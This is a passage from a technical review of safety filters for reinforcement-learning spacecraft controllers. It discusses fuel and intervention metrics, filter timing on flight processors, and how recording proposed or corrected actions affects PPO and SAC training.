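where $m$ is the spacecraft's mass and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. The forces must be the executed ones, because thrust that the filter blocks burns no fuel. Adding up the axes suits a spacecraft with separate thrusters for each axis. For a single engine that swivels, the length of the force vector is the right quantity, and it can be 1.7 times smaller for the same force. Delta-v figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula. For a sense of scale, a 12 kg spacecraft with small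 chemical thrusters (specific impulse 220 seconds) burns about 5.6 grams of propellant per metre per second.

Time to completion runs from the start of the episode until the agent meets the success condition. A failed episode has no completion time, and its fuel figure can mislead. Early in training, the unfiltered agents in the inspection study often crashed, left the area or ran out of power, so their episodes were short and used little fuel. The filter prevented most of these failures, so the filtered agents flew longer and used much more fuel. At that stage, fuel per episode mainly reflected how soon the unfiltered agents failed. Comparing only starts from which both versions succeed avoids this problem but drops the hard starts, where the filter intervenes most. Reporting the success rate next to the fuel figure helps.

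Inspection tasks also have a coverage score. In the 2024 study, 100 points on a sphere around the chief have weights that add up to 1, and an episode succeeds once the deputy has inspected points whose weights total 0.95. Episodes end at that threshold, so all competent agents finish with nearly the same coverage and differ in fuel and time instead.

The intervention rate $\rho$ and the mean correction $\kappa$ describe what the filter does to the actions themselves:

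$$\rho = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\|u_{act,t} - u_{des,t}\| > \varepsilon\big] \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|u_{act,t} - u_{des,t}\|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the bracket equals 1 at each step where the correction exceeds a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Without the tolerance, rounding errors in an optimisation-based filter would count as interventions. If an action combines thrust in newtons with torque in newton-metres, each part should first be divided by its actuator's maximum.

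Neither number measures fuel use. If the policy commands 1 N of thrust and the filter cuts it to zero, the correction saves fuel. If the policy commands no thrust and the filter brakes with 1 N, a correction of the same size uses fuel. Squaring the corrections, as an ASIF does in its optimisation, weakens the link to fuel further. One correction of 0.1 N then counts as much as a hundred of 0.01 N, although the hundred involve ten times as much thrust in total.

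Another measure is how much the torque changes from one step to the next, summed over an episode. It shows how much a filter makes thrusters or motors push back and forth. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) trains an agent to turn a spacecraft without pointing its telescope at a forbidden part of the sky. The reward separately penalizes torque and the change in torque since the previous step.

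### How one speed limit can save or waste fuel

Suppose a spacecraft has to cross 100 m and stop. We ignore orbital forces for now, along with the few seconds it takes to change speed. At 0.4 m/s, the spacecraft uses 0.4 m/s of delta-v to start and 0.4 m/s to stop, so the crossing uses 0.8 m/s in total and takes 250 seconds. If a filter caps the speed at 0.25 m/s, the crossing uses 0.5 m/s and takes 400 seconds. In general, a crossing of length $L$ at speed $v$ uses $2v$ of delta-v and takes $L/v$, so halving the speed halves the fuel and doubles the time.

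The filter can also undo this saving. Each time it brakes the spacecraft by 0.01 m/s and then speeds it up again by 0.01 m/s, it uses 0.02 m/s of delta-v and leaves the speed where it was. Fifteen such pairs use 0.3 m/s, the same amount the lower speed had saved.

| Run, with one decision per second | Steps with an intervention | Delta-v | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, policy cruises at 0.4 m/s | 0 | 0.8 m/s | 250 s |
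| Filter caps the speed at 0.25 m/s, policy keeps trying to reach 0.4 m/s | Almost all of 400 | 0.5 m/s | 400 s |
| Policy cruises at 0.25 m/s, filter makes 15 pairs of opposite corrections | 30 of 400 | 0.8 m/s | 400 s |

The filter in the second row intervenes almost constantly and saves fuel. In the third row, it intervenes on fewer than 8% of steps and wastes as much fuel as the low speed saves.

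In orbit, flying slowly has a cost of its own. If the deputy descends to the chief from 100 m directly above it, at constant speed and in a straight line, its thrusters also have to cancel the forces in the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. Integrating those forces over the crossing gives

$$\Delta v = 2v + 2nL + \frac{3n^2L^2}{2v}$$

The middle term comes from the Coriolis force and is 0.21 m/s at any speed. The last term is the fuel used to resist the outward push, which lasts longer in a slow crossing. The total is 1.05 m/s at 0.4 m/s and 0.77 m/s at 0.25 m/s, so the cap still saves fuel. Fuel use is lowest at about 0.09 m/s. A filter that held the deputy below that speed would increase both fuel use and crossing time.

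### Correction, path and retraining

When an agent trained with a filter uses more or less fuel than one trained without it, the difference has three parts. The filter's corrections add or remove thrust directly. They also move the spacecraft onto a different path, where the policy proposes different actions. The policy may also have learned to behave differently because it trained with the filter.

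Write $\pi_0$ for a policy trained without the filter and $\pi_f$ for one trained with it. Let $V(\pi, \text{on})$ and $V(\pi, \text{off})$ be a policy's average delta-v with the filter switched on and off, over the same set of starts. Then

$$V(\pi_f, \text{on}) - V(\pi_0, \text{off}) = E_{corr} + E_{path} + E_{train}$$

with

$$E_{corr} = \frac{\Delta t}{m}\sum_t \big(\|u_{act,t}\|_1 - \|u_{des,t}\|_1\big)$$

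$$E_{path} = \frac{\Delta t}{m}\sum_t \|u_{des,t}\|_1 - V(\pi_0, \text{off})$$

$$E_{train} = V(\pi_f, \text{on}) - V(\pi_0, \text{on})$$

The subscript 1 stands for the sum of the absolute forces on the three axes. Both sums run over episodes that $\pi_0$ flies with the filter on, and are again averaged over the starts. Computing $E_{corr}$ requires only the log, while $E_{path}$ also requires unfiltered runs from the same starts, and $E_{train}$ also requires a second trained policy. Yang and Ben-Larbi add their filter only after training, so their $E_{train}$ is zero by design.

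A large correction term means that the policy and the filter disagree a lot, but fuel use can still be almost unchanged. Suppose the policy in the second row of the table proposes full thrust whenever it is well below 0.4 m/s. Full thrust would add 0.083 m/s every second, so over 400 seconds the filter blocks about 33 m/s of proposed thrust, and $E_{corr}$ is about −33 m/s. The policy keeps proposing full thrust only because the filter keeps it well below 0.4 m/s, so the same proposals appear in $E_{path}$ as an increase of about 33 m/s. The two terms add up to a saving of 0.3 m/s.

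### Inspection with six degrees of freedom

In their inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues directly measured fuel use with and without a filter. The deputy weighs 12 kg, as in the docking task, but it must also turn to point its camera, and it can inspect only sunlit points. The policy chooses three forces and three torques every 10 seconds. The reward includes a penalty of 0.02 per metre per second of delta-v, so these agents, unlike those in the docking task, have a direct incentive to save fuel.

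The filter is an explicit ASIF. When two constraints conflict, it can relax any constraint except the minimum distance, but its optimisation heavily penalises doing so. The table gives the average share of time steps in violation. Agents labelled "filtered" used the filter in both training and flight, and those labelled "unfiltered" used it in neither.

| Constraint | Limit | Unfiltered | Filtered |
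|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the chief | At least 15 m | 0.144% | 0 |
| Speed | At most $0.2 + 7.5nd$, or 0.97 m/s at 100 m | 4.242% | 0.001% |
| Range | At most 800 m | 0.003% | 0 |
| Coasting path | Clear of the chief for 500 s if the thrusters fail | 0.989% | 0 |
| Speed along each axis | At most 5 m/s | 0 | 0.061 to 0.079% |
| Angle between camera and Sun | At least 40° | 0.496% | 0 |
| Temperature of one side | At most 10 °C | 0 | 0.007% |
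| Battery charge | At least 1 kJ | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation about each axis | At most 2° per second | 0 | 0 |
| Any constraint | | 4.736% | 0.215% |

Dunlap and colleagues used PPO to train ten agents with the filter and ten without it, then tested each on the same 100 starts. Both groups learned the task, with average coverage scores of 0.957 with the filter and 0.955 without it. The filtered agents used 46% more delta-v (15.94 m/s compared with 10.89 m/s), took about 8% longer (3,264 seconds compared with 3,031) and used roughly three times as much torque. With the chemical thrusters assumed above, the extra fuel would be about 28 grams.

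The longer episodes explain little of the extra fuel use. Delta-v per second of flight rose by about 36%, so the filtered agents mostly thrust harder or more often. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the increase to the control needed to avoid unsafe states. That is plausible, but their experiment compares $V(\pi_f, \text{on})$ with $V(\pi_0, \text{off})$, so it measures only the sum of the three effects. The corrections may have added 5 m/s, or the filtered agents may have learned a wasteful style of flying that would persist with the filter off. Separating these possibilities requires testing each policy both with and without the filter in a factorial comparison.

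The way the filter runs between policy decisions may also contribute. The policy acts every 10 seconds, but the filter acts every second and treats the last executed action as the new proposal until the policy decides again. If the filter brakes at the 2-second mark, the braking can continue for eight more seconds, even after the danger has passed. This wastes fuel if the correction added thrust and may save fuel if it removed some. It also makes the intervention rate ambiguous, because the executed action differs from the policy's proposal in nine of those ten seconds but may differ from the filter's input in only one.

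The fuel figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes them robust to outliers, but the filter may increase fuel use most in exactly those episodes. The violations suggest this may have happened. A deputy can exceed 5 m/s along an axis without breaking the distance-dependent speed limit only if it is more than 620 m from the chief. Filtered agents did so in about 0.2% of time steps, although every episode began within 100 m. At least a few of those flights must have used far more fuel than usual, which would hardly affect the interquartile mean but would show up in a plain mean or a 95th percentile.

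*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) later extended the task to several deputies and kept the filter. It compares ways for the agents to observe one another, so its comparisons do not show what the extra fuel was used for.

### Fuel differences that have nothing to do with the filter

A 46% increase is large for a mission, but other design choices can change fuel use by more. Pilone and Bucchioni varied several of them one at a time for an inspector near a sphere of 50 m radius, in a circular orbit 400 km up. In their first set-up, the inspector chose among 30 viewpoints on orbits that need no fuel, and used fuel only to transfer between them. A conventional planner that took fuel into account used 6.8 m/s per episode. Adding the option to drift cut this to 3.4 m/s, and the planner drifted in 63% of its decisions.

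The benefit depended on an accurate record of the inspector's position. Drifting leaves the inspector between viewpoints. When the record still showed it at the last viewpoint, the planner calculated the next transfer from the wrong place, and the inspector entered the keep-out zone in 32.5% of episodes. A simple learning agent with the same faulty record could not distinguish safe drifts from dangerous ones, so it learned to avoid drifting and used 12.6 m/s of delta-v.

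In a second set-up, a PPO agent chose its thrust every 10 seconds. It used 8 to 12 m/s of fuel no matter how the authors adjusted the reward, and it picked an explicit coasting action less than 1% of the time. The authors then lengthened the credit window, the stretch of later events that the algorithm uses to judge an action. With a window of one orbit, fuel use roughly halved to under 6 m/s, and coverage was 98%.

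In PPO, this window usually depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and a second factor $\lambda$. An outcome $k$ decisions later gets a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, so the effective window is $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ decisions. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) lists $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.929$ for its inspection agents, which gives a window of about 12 decisions. One orbit at 400 km takes about 92 minutes, or some 550 decisions at 10-second intervals. The critic's estimate of future return can extend the horizon somewhat, but an agent with a 12-decision window gets little direct evidence that drifting is worthwhile, and switching off the filter won't fix any fuel waste that results.

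DreamerV3, a model-based algorithm, used 22 to 33 m/s of delta-v on the same task. It learns a model of the environment and trains on episodes simulated by that model, but the model had effectively left out fuel use. When Pilone and Bucchioni cut the delta-v by 72%, the return the model predicted hardly changed.

The barrier filter kept all 2,000 test episodes out of the keep-out zone with average coverage at 99.2%, so it did not visibly harm the primary task. The text gives no delta-v for these runs, and the filter could have raised or lowered fuel use. There is reason to expect higher fuel use for an agent that drifts a lot, because it proposes zero thrust while drifting. Any correction at those steps adds fuel, so $E_{corr}$ cannot be negative there. The changed path could still save fuel later, for instance by preventing a recovery that would use a lot of it.

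The paper also doesn't specify which agent the filter was protecting. The unfiltered violation rate of 33% almost matches that of the planner with the faulty position record. If the filter was protecting that planner, much of its work was compensating for a fault that better tracking would have removed, and its effect on fuel use would be little evidence of how a filter affects a sound agent.

### When the secondary objective is to communicate rarely

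A filter can also improve a secondary objective, even when each intervention makes it worse. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next measurement. Each measurement uses sensing, computing and network capacity, so longer intervals are better. The agents chose from eight intervals, ranging from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds for a pendulum, and from 0.04 to 0.32 seconds for both a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and a cart balancing a pole.

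The simplex filter predicts the tilt at the end of the chosen interval and checks it. When the backup controller takes over, the interval drops to its minimum, so an intervention can't lengthen the interval at that step. Each intervention also subtracts 100 from the training reward.

Haroon and colleagues then removed both the filter and the penalty and retrained the agents:

| System | Mean interval with filter and penalty | Mean interval without either | Steps with an intervention |
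|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.37% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.96% |

On the cart-pole, agents without the filter took about 300 samples in a 50-second episode, compared with about 160 for agents with it. The filter's interventions cannot explain the difference, because they are rare and would increase the number of samples. Even if every intervention had replaced the longest interval with the shortest, the quadrotor's average interval would have fallen by less than 0.006 seconds. The agents must have learned different policies. Haroon and colleagues argue that the filter restricts the agent during training in a way that lets it commit to long intervals.

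The filter and the penalty were removed together, so how much each contributed to the gain is unknown. The authors also tested agents that had no filter to override them but received an adjustable penalty for failing the same safety check. These agents reached 0.304 seconds on the pendulum, 0.149 on the cart-pole and 0.188 on the quadrotor. They did better than agents with neither filter nor penalty on the pendulum but worse on the other two systems, so a penalty alone probably does not account for the gain. This evidence is indirect and inconclusive, because this penalty changed during training and the original one was fixed.

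The gain also depends on when training stops. The intervals in the table come from the saved policy with the best average reward per step, averaged over three seeds. By the end of training, the filtered agents' intervals averaged only 0.150 seconds on the cart-pole and 0.151 seconds on the quadrotor, shorter than those of the best unfiltered agents. The filter was then intervening in about 12% of steps on both systems.

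The advantage in communication disappeared in a harder test, with a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. Haroon and colleagues used SAC for this test, whereas the agents in the table learned with a deep Q-network, an off-policy method that scores each action on a fixed list. The mean interval was 0.302 seconds with the filter and about 0.310 without it. The filter never intervened in the final tests, but the measure of sideways tilt was nearly twice as high when the agent trained without it (0.085, compared with 0.044). This comparison used a single seed, so the small difference in intervals is not evidence that the filter shortens them.

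Steadiness is also a secondary objective, and agents that sample infrequently lose a lot of it. In a single-seed comparison on the pendulum, a conventional method that picks the longest interval its stability test allows reached a sampling interval of 0.202 seconds, about half the learned agent's average. But the pendulum swung more than twenty times as far under the learned agent, measured by the square root of the summed squared angle over the episode, though both methods kept it within its limits. A table that listed only the intervals would hide this trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the application.

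The mean interval is also a poor measure of how the agent spaces its samples. The learned agents sample often when the system is close to failure and less often when it is steady. When a conventional controller sampled at a fixed interval equal to the learned agent's average, it lost control of all three systems in the table within about 2.4 seconds.

### Processor time

For processor time, unlike fuel, the worst case matters more than the average. A filter that usually takes a millisecond but occasionally takes a minute will sometimes leave the spacecraft without a command. In the timing study, Dunlap and colleagues measured both average and worst-case times on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant board. The task was inspection with translational motion only, and the filters enforced six constraints. The authors estimate that such a system would not need to run more than 10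 times per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per decision.

On the radiation-tolerant board, the neural network typically took 0.025 milliseconds. The filters, which received random actions as proposals, took longer:

| Filter | Typical time | Longest observed time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ASIF | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit ASIF, 20 s backup simulated in 10 s steps | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Implicit ASIF, 20 s backup simulated in 1 s steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
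| Discrete-time ASIF | 4 to 15 ms | 60 s |

The discrete-time version checks the state a full time step ahead, which suits a filter that runs infrequently. The check generally makes the problem nonlinear, so the fast solver for quadratic programs no longer works. The authors stopped the nonlinear solver after 60 seconds, so some problems would have taken even longer. They recommend the explicit ASIF instead.

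The commercial boards were slower, at about 3 to 7 milliseconds for the explicit ASIF, but they ran Python while the radiation-tolerant board ran C++, so the difference doesn't show which hardware is faster. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every configuration except the discrete-time one can run 10 times per second, which allows 100 milliseconds per run. In their own results, however, the explicit ASIF once took 148 milliseconds on one commercial board, and an implicit ASIF once took 543 on another. Both happened in tests that included states outside the safe set. The system may be in such a state after a disturbance, when a delay would do the most harm.

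The policy also affects the filter's processor time. With one-second steps and a loose tolerance, the discrete-time filter needed up to 17 seconds to correct random actions from safe states. The longest time was 12 milliseconds when the actions came from a trained network with all its sensor inputs, and 1.3 seconds when they came from a network that received only position and velocity. Good proposals need little correction, so the solver finishes sooner. The explicit ASIF ran no faster with a trained network on this board, where the network and filter together took about the sum of their separate times. For filters with a nonlinear solver, timing tests should use the trained policy to measure typical times and deliberately bad proposals to measure the worst case.

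These measurements date from 2024 and cover a fairly simple system. Adding rotation or a robotic arm enlarges the optimisation. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) deal with this by splitting the control of a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling target into translation, attitude and arm control. Each part has its own small quadratic program and takes the safe commands from the parts before it as known inputs. They report that the filters ran efficiently in a detailed simulator at various tumbling rates. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) includes a real-time hardware demonstration of a learned controller for close-range operations under barrier constraints.

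## Connecting the filter to training: what the learner is told

When a filter changes an action during training, the learning algorithm can record either the action the policy proposed or the one the machine executed. The reward and next observation come from the executed action. Hamilton and colleagues describe six training configurations that handle this differently. They tested five and left the sixth, the Neural Simplex architecture, for later work.

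In the table, $o$ and $o'$ are the observations before and after the step, $r$ is the reward, and $p$ is a penalty, written as a negative number. PPO also stores the critic's value estimate $v$ and the log probability $\ell(u)$ that the policy gave to the action. A hat marks a simulated quantity.

| Configuration | SAC stores | PPO stores |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $(o, u_{des}, r, o')$ | $(o, u_{des}, r, v, \ell(u_{des}))$ |
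| No filter, violations penalised | As above, with $r + p$ during a violation | As above, with $r + p$ during a violation |
| Filter, no penalty | $(o, u_{des}, r, o')$ | $(o, u_{des}, r, v, \ell(u_{des}))$ |
| Filter, interventions penalised | As above, with $r + p$ at an intervention | As above, with $r + p$ at an intervention |
| Filter, corrected action recorded | $(o, u_{act}, r, o')$ | $(o, u_{act}, r, v, \ell(u_{act}))$ |
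| Neural Simplex | At an intervention, both $(o, u_{act}, r, o')$ and $(o, u_{des}, \hat r, \hat o')$ | Not defined |

The filter without a penalty produces the same kind of record as no filter at all, but $r$ and $o'$ now come from $u_{act}$.

### What the two algorithms do with a stored step

SAC's critic learns a function $Q(o,u)$, the return to expect after taking action $u$ at observation $o$. Each stored step moves $Q(o,u)$ towards

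$$r + \gamma\, Q(o', u')$$

where $u'$ is an action that the current policy would choose at $o'$. (SAC also adds its entropy bonus here.) The actor then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$. It makes no difference who chose $u$, as long as $r$ and $o'$ really followed from it.

PPO raises or lowers the probability of the stored actions themselves. For each step it computes an advantage $A$, which is how much better things went than the critic expected, and adjusts the policy to increase

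$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{new}(u \mid o)}{\pi_{old}(u \mid o)}$$

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, which is 0.2 in the docking runs. This calculation treats every stored action as a sample from $\pi_{old}$. If an action came from another source, the result no longer estimates how the policy's actions affect the return.

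### Training without a filter

Without a filter, the proposed action is the one executed, so both algorithms learn the true consequences of what they propose. But the basic docking reward does not penalize speeding. A deputy that is 120 m from the chief and flying at 0.6 m/s is over the limit, but it loses no reward unless it later crashes, so the learner has little incentive to stay under the limit at that distance.

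The penalised version subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step over the limit, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of excess. The learner discovers the limit by exceeding it, which is fine in a simulator but rarely acceptable on real hardware. The penalised version was consistently among the best configurations in the docking ablation. Neither version trains the policy with the filter, so adding the filter at deployment will change how the machine responds.

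### Filtering with and without a penalty

A learner that trains with a filter and no penalty gets an accurate record of an environment in which the filter is part of the plant. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this the naive record in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and expect it to suit on-policy algorithms, because the stored action is one that the policy sampled. The best policy for this environment is also the best for the filtered machine. Training this way need not reduce performance if the filter is permissive enough. Oh and colleagues found that SAC agents trained with such filters did as well in the end as agents trained without one.

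However, the naive record can leave the learner with no basis for preferring one proposed action to another. In the one-dimensional speed-limit example, the ASIF replaces both zero thrust and full thrust with the same slight braking, so the reward and the next observation are identical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and analyses how it removes information from the policy gradient.

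The 2025 paper compares placing the filter in the environment, as in all the configurations above, with placing it inside the policy as a differentiable layer, where the learning algorithm computes gradients through it. Aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. The speed-limit example suggests why. When a blocked proposal changes slightly, the layer's output stays the same, so the gradient in that direction is zero. With the filter in the environment, proposals that happen to fall on the permitted side still lead to different outcomes, which the learner can use. This result complicates a 2020 argument by Gros and co-authors, as reported by Krasowski and colleagues, that policy-gradient methods need the projection inside the gradient for stable learning.

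Without a penalty for interventions, a blocked proposal and a permitted one can earn the same reward. A constant penalty lowers the reward for blocked proposals, but by the same amount for all of them. If the penalty grows with the correction, a proposal that is slightly too strong loses less reward than one that is far too strong, and the reward then indicates which direction to adjust.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on a quadrotor that had to hold its position in a vertical plane, using five algorithm variants with ten seeds each. The penalised record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both with filters that replace an action and with those that project it onto the nearest safe one. It even beat the average of the unfiltered agents. The naive record did much worse with projection than with replacement, perhaps partly because of aliasing.

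The docking results also seem to include an unplanned test of how large the penalty for each intervention should be. Hamilton and colleagues set it at 0.001. A deputy closing at 0.4 m/s earns 0.005 per step for its progress, so an agent that let the filter hold its speed would lose only a fifth of that reward to the penalty. However, the penalised configurations also list the 0.1 penalty for speeding, and some filters seem to have held the deputy very slightly above the limit.

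The effective penalty was probably about a hundred times larger with the explicit simplex filter than with the implicit one, judging by the test returns of the PPO agents in two dimensions. Agents trained without a penalty averaged −22.5 with the explicit filter, roughly what 242 interventions would subtract at 0.1 each. With the implicit filter they averaged +2.0, so their 137 interventions subtracted almost nothing. Agents trained with the penalty had about 1 intervention per episode with the explicit filter and 108 with the implicit one. The two filters differ in other ways as well, so the penalty may not explain all of that difference.

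### Recording the corrected action

With PPO, storing the action that the machine actually executed failed in all eight docking set-ups, even though it makes the record physically accurate and shows the learner what the filter considers safe. The table gives the results with the filter on.

| Filter | Success, 2D | Mean correction, 2D | Success, 3D | Mean correction, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 0% | 12.8 | 0% | 19.5 |
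| Explicit ASIF | 0% | 9.8 | 0% | 18.4 |
| Implicit simplex | 2.3% | 4.9 | 2.9% | 18.1 |
| Implicit ASIF | 0% | 9.6 | 2.9% | 5.4 |

With the same explicit simplex filter and a penalty for interventions instead, PPO agents docked in 88% of tests in two dimensions and 94% in three. All three configurations trained with the implicit ASIF in three dimensions had exactly the same average return, episode length and success rate, so the executed flights must have been the same whatever the policy proposed. This shows a fault in the filter and is not evidence about how to record actions.

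Each thrust component has to lie between −1 and 1, so two permitted actions can differ by at most 2.8 in two dimensions and 3.5 in three. The corrections in the table are far larger, so the policies must have been proposing thrusts well outside the permitted range. PPO's network could do this because its output layer was linear, whereas SAC's ended in a tanh function that kept every component within bounds.

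The simulator also seems to have executed these oversized thrusts when the filter was off. In those runs, agents trained with the three-dimensional explicit simplex filter lasted about 15 steps and averaged a return of about −23. At the stated penalty rates, a return that low requires speeds more than 10 m/s above the limit, but full thrust on all three axes would have produced only about 2 m/s in that time. Clipping each proposed thrust to the actuators' range before sending it to the filter or the plant would have prevented this.

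The two-dimensional explicit simplex filter intervened at nearly all of the 371 steps in an average episode. This alone may explain why no agent docked, because a deputy that travels at the speed limit all the way in arrives too fast to dock.

Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the proposals grew so large because the filter's interventions near the boundary led to too much exploitation and kept the agents from exploring other options. They did not test this. The update rule could also explain the growth, but that is untested too.

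Suppose that on one axis the policy samples its proposals from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 1.5$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, and the filter replaces every proposal with 0. A stored action $u$ with advantage $A$ moves the mean in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

If the proposed actions are recorded, samples of 1.3 and 1.7 are equally likely and lead to the same outcome. Their contributions of $-0.8A$ and $+0.8A$ cancel, so the policy does not change. If the corrected action is recorded instead, every contribution is $-6A$. A positive advantage then pulls the mean towards 0, so the policy imitates the filter, while a negative one pushes the mean further from 0, beyond what the thruster can deliver.

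In the next round the filter again replaces every proposal with 0. The flight is unchanged, so the reward stays the same even though the proposals have become worse, and nothing in the data corrects them. PPO's clip slows each round of updates without changing its direction. One way to test this explanation would be to repeat the runs with bounded outputs, which would keep the corrections small, and check whether the agents learned to dock.

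The pendulum task allows a cleaner comparison of the two algorithms. PPO agents trained on corrected actions needed the filter on about 28 of 200 steps, and without it they balanced the pendulum for only 65 steps on average. PPO agents from the other configurations needed no interventions. SAC agents trained on corrected actions balanced it for the full 200 steps with or without the filter. However, the listed discount factor is 0.99 for SAC and zero for PPO, which would make PPO learn only from each step's immediate reward. The docking runs don't show whether the algorithm or the discount factor explains the difference, because SAC docked in at most 11% of tests under any configuration.

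SAC can learn from corrected actions because each is recorded with the outcome it actually produced. Blocked actions never appear in the data, so the critic has to extrapolate their value from other actions. If its estimate is too high, the actor will propose them. Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the safe action helped with projection and hurt with replacement. This fits the idea that recording the executed action does less harm when it is close to the proposed one, though their averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms.

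### Adding a simulated outcome for the blocked action

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, tested the corrected-action record on an inverted pendulum. They used TRPO, an on-policy forerunner of PPO, and DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. For each algorithm, they compared a version that stored the backup's action whenever the filter blocked a proposal with one that stored the blocked action with a large penalty and then ended the episode safely.

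After a million training steps, they ran each policy from the same 1,000 starts and ended a run at the first action from which the backup could not have recovered. Every run of the policies trained on backup actions ended this way, after about 15 of 500 steps on average, but no run of the penalised policies did. Replacing blocked actions with random safe ones instead of the backup's also led to failure in all 1,000 runs.

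DDPG's failure shows that training on corrected actions can fail even with an off-policy algorithm. But the two versions differed in when training episodes ended as well as in what they stored, and Phan and colleagues trained only one policy per version. They also tested the policies without a filter, so the figures are weak evidence of how the policies would perform with one.

The Neural Simplex architecture uses the penalised approach to retrain a policy while the machine is working. When the decision logic hands control to the backup, the neural network keeps proposing actions in the background. At each step, a simulation applies the network's action for one time step and stores the result:

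$$(s,\ u_{des},\ \hat s',\ \hat r) \qquad \text{with } \hat s' = f(s, u_{des})$$

If the action is unrecoverable, $\hat r$ is a large fixed penalty. The penalty is needed because a one-step simulation often shows nothing wrong even when a violation has become unavoidable. The original design never stores the backup's action, because Phan and colleagues expected that storing it would lead the network to imitate the backup and lose performance. Hamilton and colleagues describe a version that stores both the proposed action and the backup's action. Krasowski and colleagues found that storing both the penalised proposal and the safe action worked less well than storing the penalised proposal alone, which is mild evidence for the original design.

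This approach suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from isolated steps. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, estimates advantages from sequences of consecutive steps, and a simulated action that was never executed has no next step. Hamilton and colleagues report that they are working on an on-policy version.

Phan and colleagues tried retraining on a rover that had to reach a target between 12 obstacles. They ran it from 10,000 starts, and the backup took over in 456 of those runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starts. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less. But the gain was not steady. After 20,000 updates, more runs timed out than before retraining (49 compared with 35), and the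 average return was slightly lower.

They also retrained a controller for an artificial pancreas, whose backup turns off the insulin pump. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. They had deliberately under-trained the starting network, so the result is better evidence of how quickly the method repairs a bad controller than of how much it improves a good one.

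### Where to charge for fuel

A reward that includes fuel needs a rule for whether to count the proposed or the executed thrust when the two differ. The four records that Krasowski and colleagues compare all use the reward for the executed action. This is the right default for fuel, since only executed thrust burns it.

Penalizing proposed thrust can give a very different total from penalizing executed thrust. In the 100 m crossing where the filter capped the speed at 0.25 m/s, the policy proposed about 33 m/s of delta-v and the thrusters delivered 0.5 m/s. At the inspection task's rate of 0.02 per metre per second, the penalty is 0.01 on executed thrust and about 0.67 on proposed thrust. The larger penalty indirectly penalizes interventions, so it will discourage the policy from proposing actions that the filter overrides, but it overstates the fuel used.

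When the filter adds thrust, a penalty on proposed thrust makes the opposite error and undercounts fuel use. Suppose a deputy follows the speed limit from 100 m to 20 m. The limit falls from 0.41 to 0.24 m/s, so the deputy must slow by about 0.16 m/s, ignoring orbital forces. A policy that brakes by itself is penalized for that thrust, while one that proposes zero thrust and lets the filter brake is not, although the spacecraft uses the same fuel. The reward therefore encourages the policy to leave the braking to the filter.

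How the fuel term behaves also depends on the record:

- **No filter.** The two thrusts are the same, so the rule makes no difference. The policy learns the fuel cost of its own flying but not that of any corrections the filter will make later.
- **Filter, no penalty.** A charge on executed thrust makes the learner pay for corrections that burn fuel and credits it for those that save fuel. Aliasing remains, because proposals that the filter turns into the same action also incur the same charge.
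- **Filter, interventions penalised.** Thrust that the filter adds now costs the learner twice, once as fuel and once as a correction. Thrust that it removes costs the learner once, even though removing it saved fuel. A strong penalty can therefore outweigh the fuel term and teach the policy to avoid fuel-saving interventions.
- **Corrected action recorded.** The charge has to be on executed thrust. Otherwise, identical stored actions would carry different fuel costs depending on proposals that the record leaves out.
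- **Neural Simplex.** The real record should charge for executed thrust and the simulated one for proposed thrust, since the simulation executes the proposal. In the rover experiment a fixed penalty replaces the whole reward for a blocked action, which would remove any fuel charge from that record.

Even with the right rule, the penalty can arrive too late to be useful. If the deputy speeds up and the filter brakes it a minute later, the fuel for braking counts against the later steps. In the PPO docking runs, the discount factor and $\lambda$ give a credit window of about nine steps, so little of the penalty is assigned directly to the acceleration that led to the braking.

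The pendulum reward in the ablation study subtracts $0.001u^2$ and defines $u$ as the network's control, but doesn't make clear whether the penalty in a filtered run uses the network's torque or the backup's. The ambiguity hardly matters here, because full torque lowers the reward by only 0.225 per step, out of a maximum of 5.

### A quadrotor that trains with its filter

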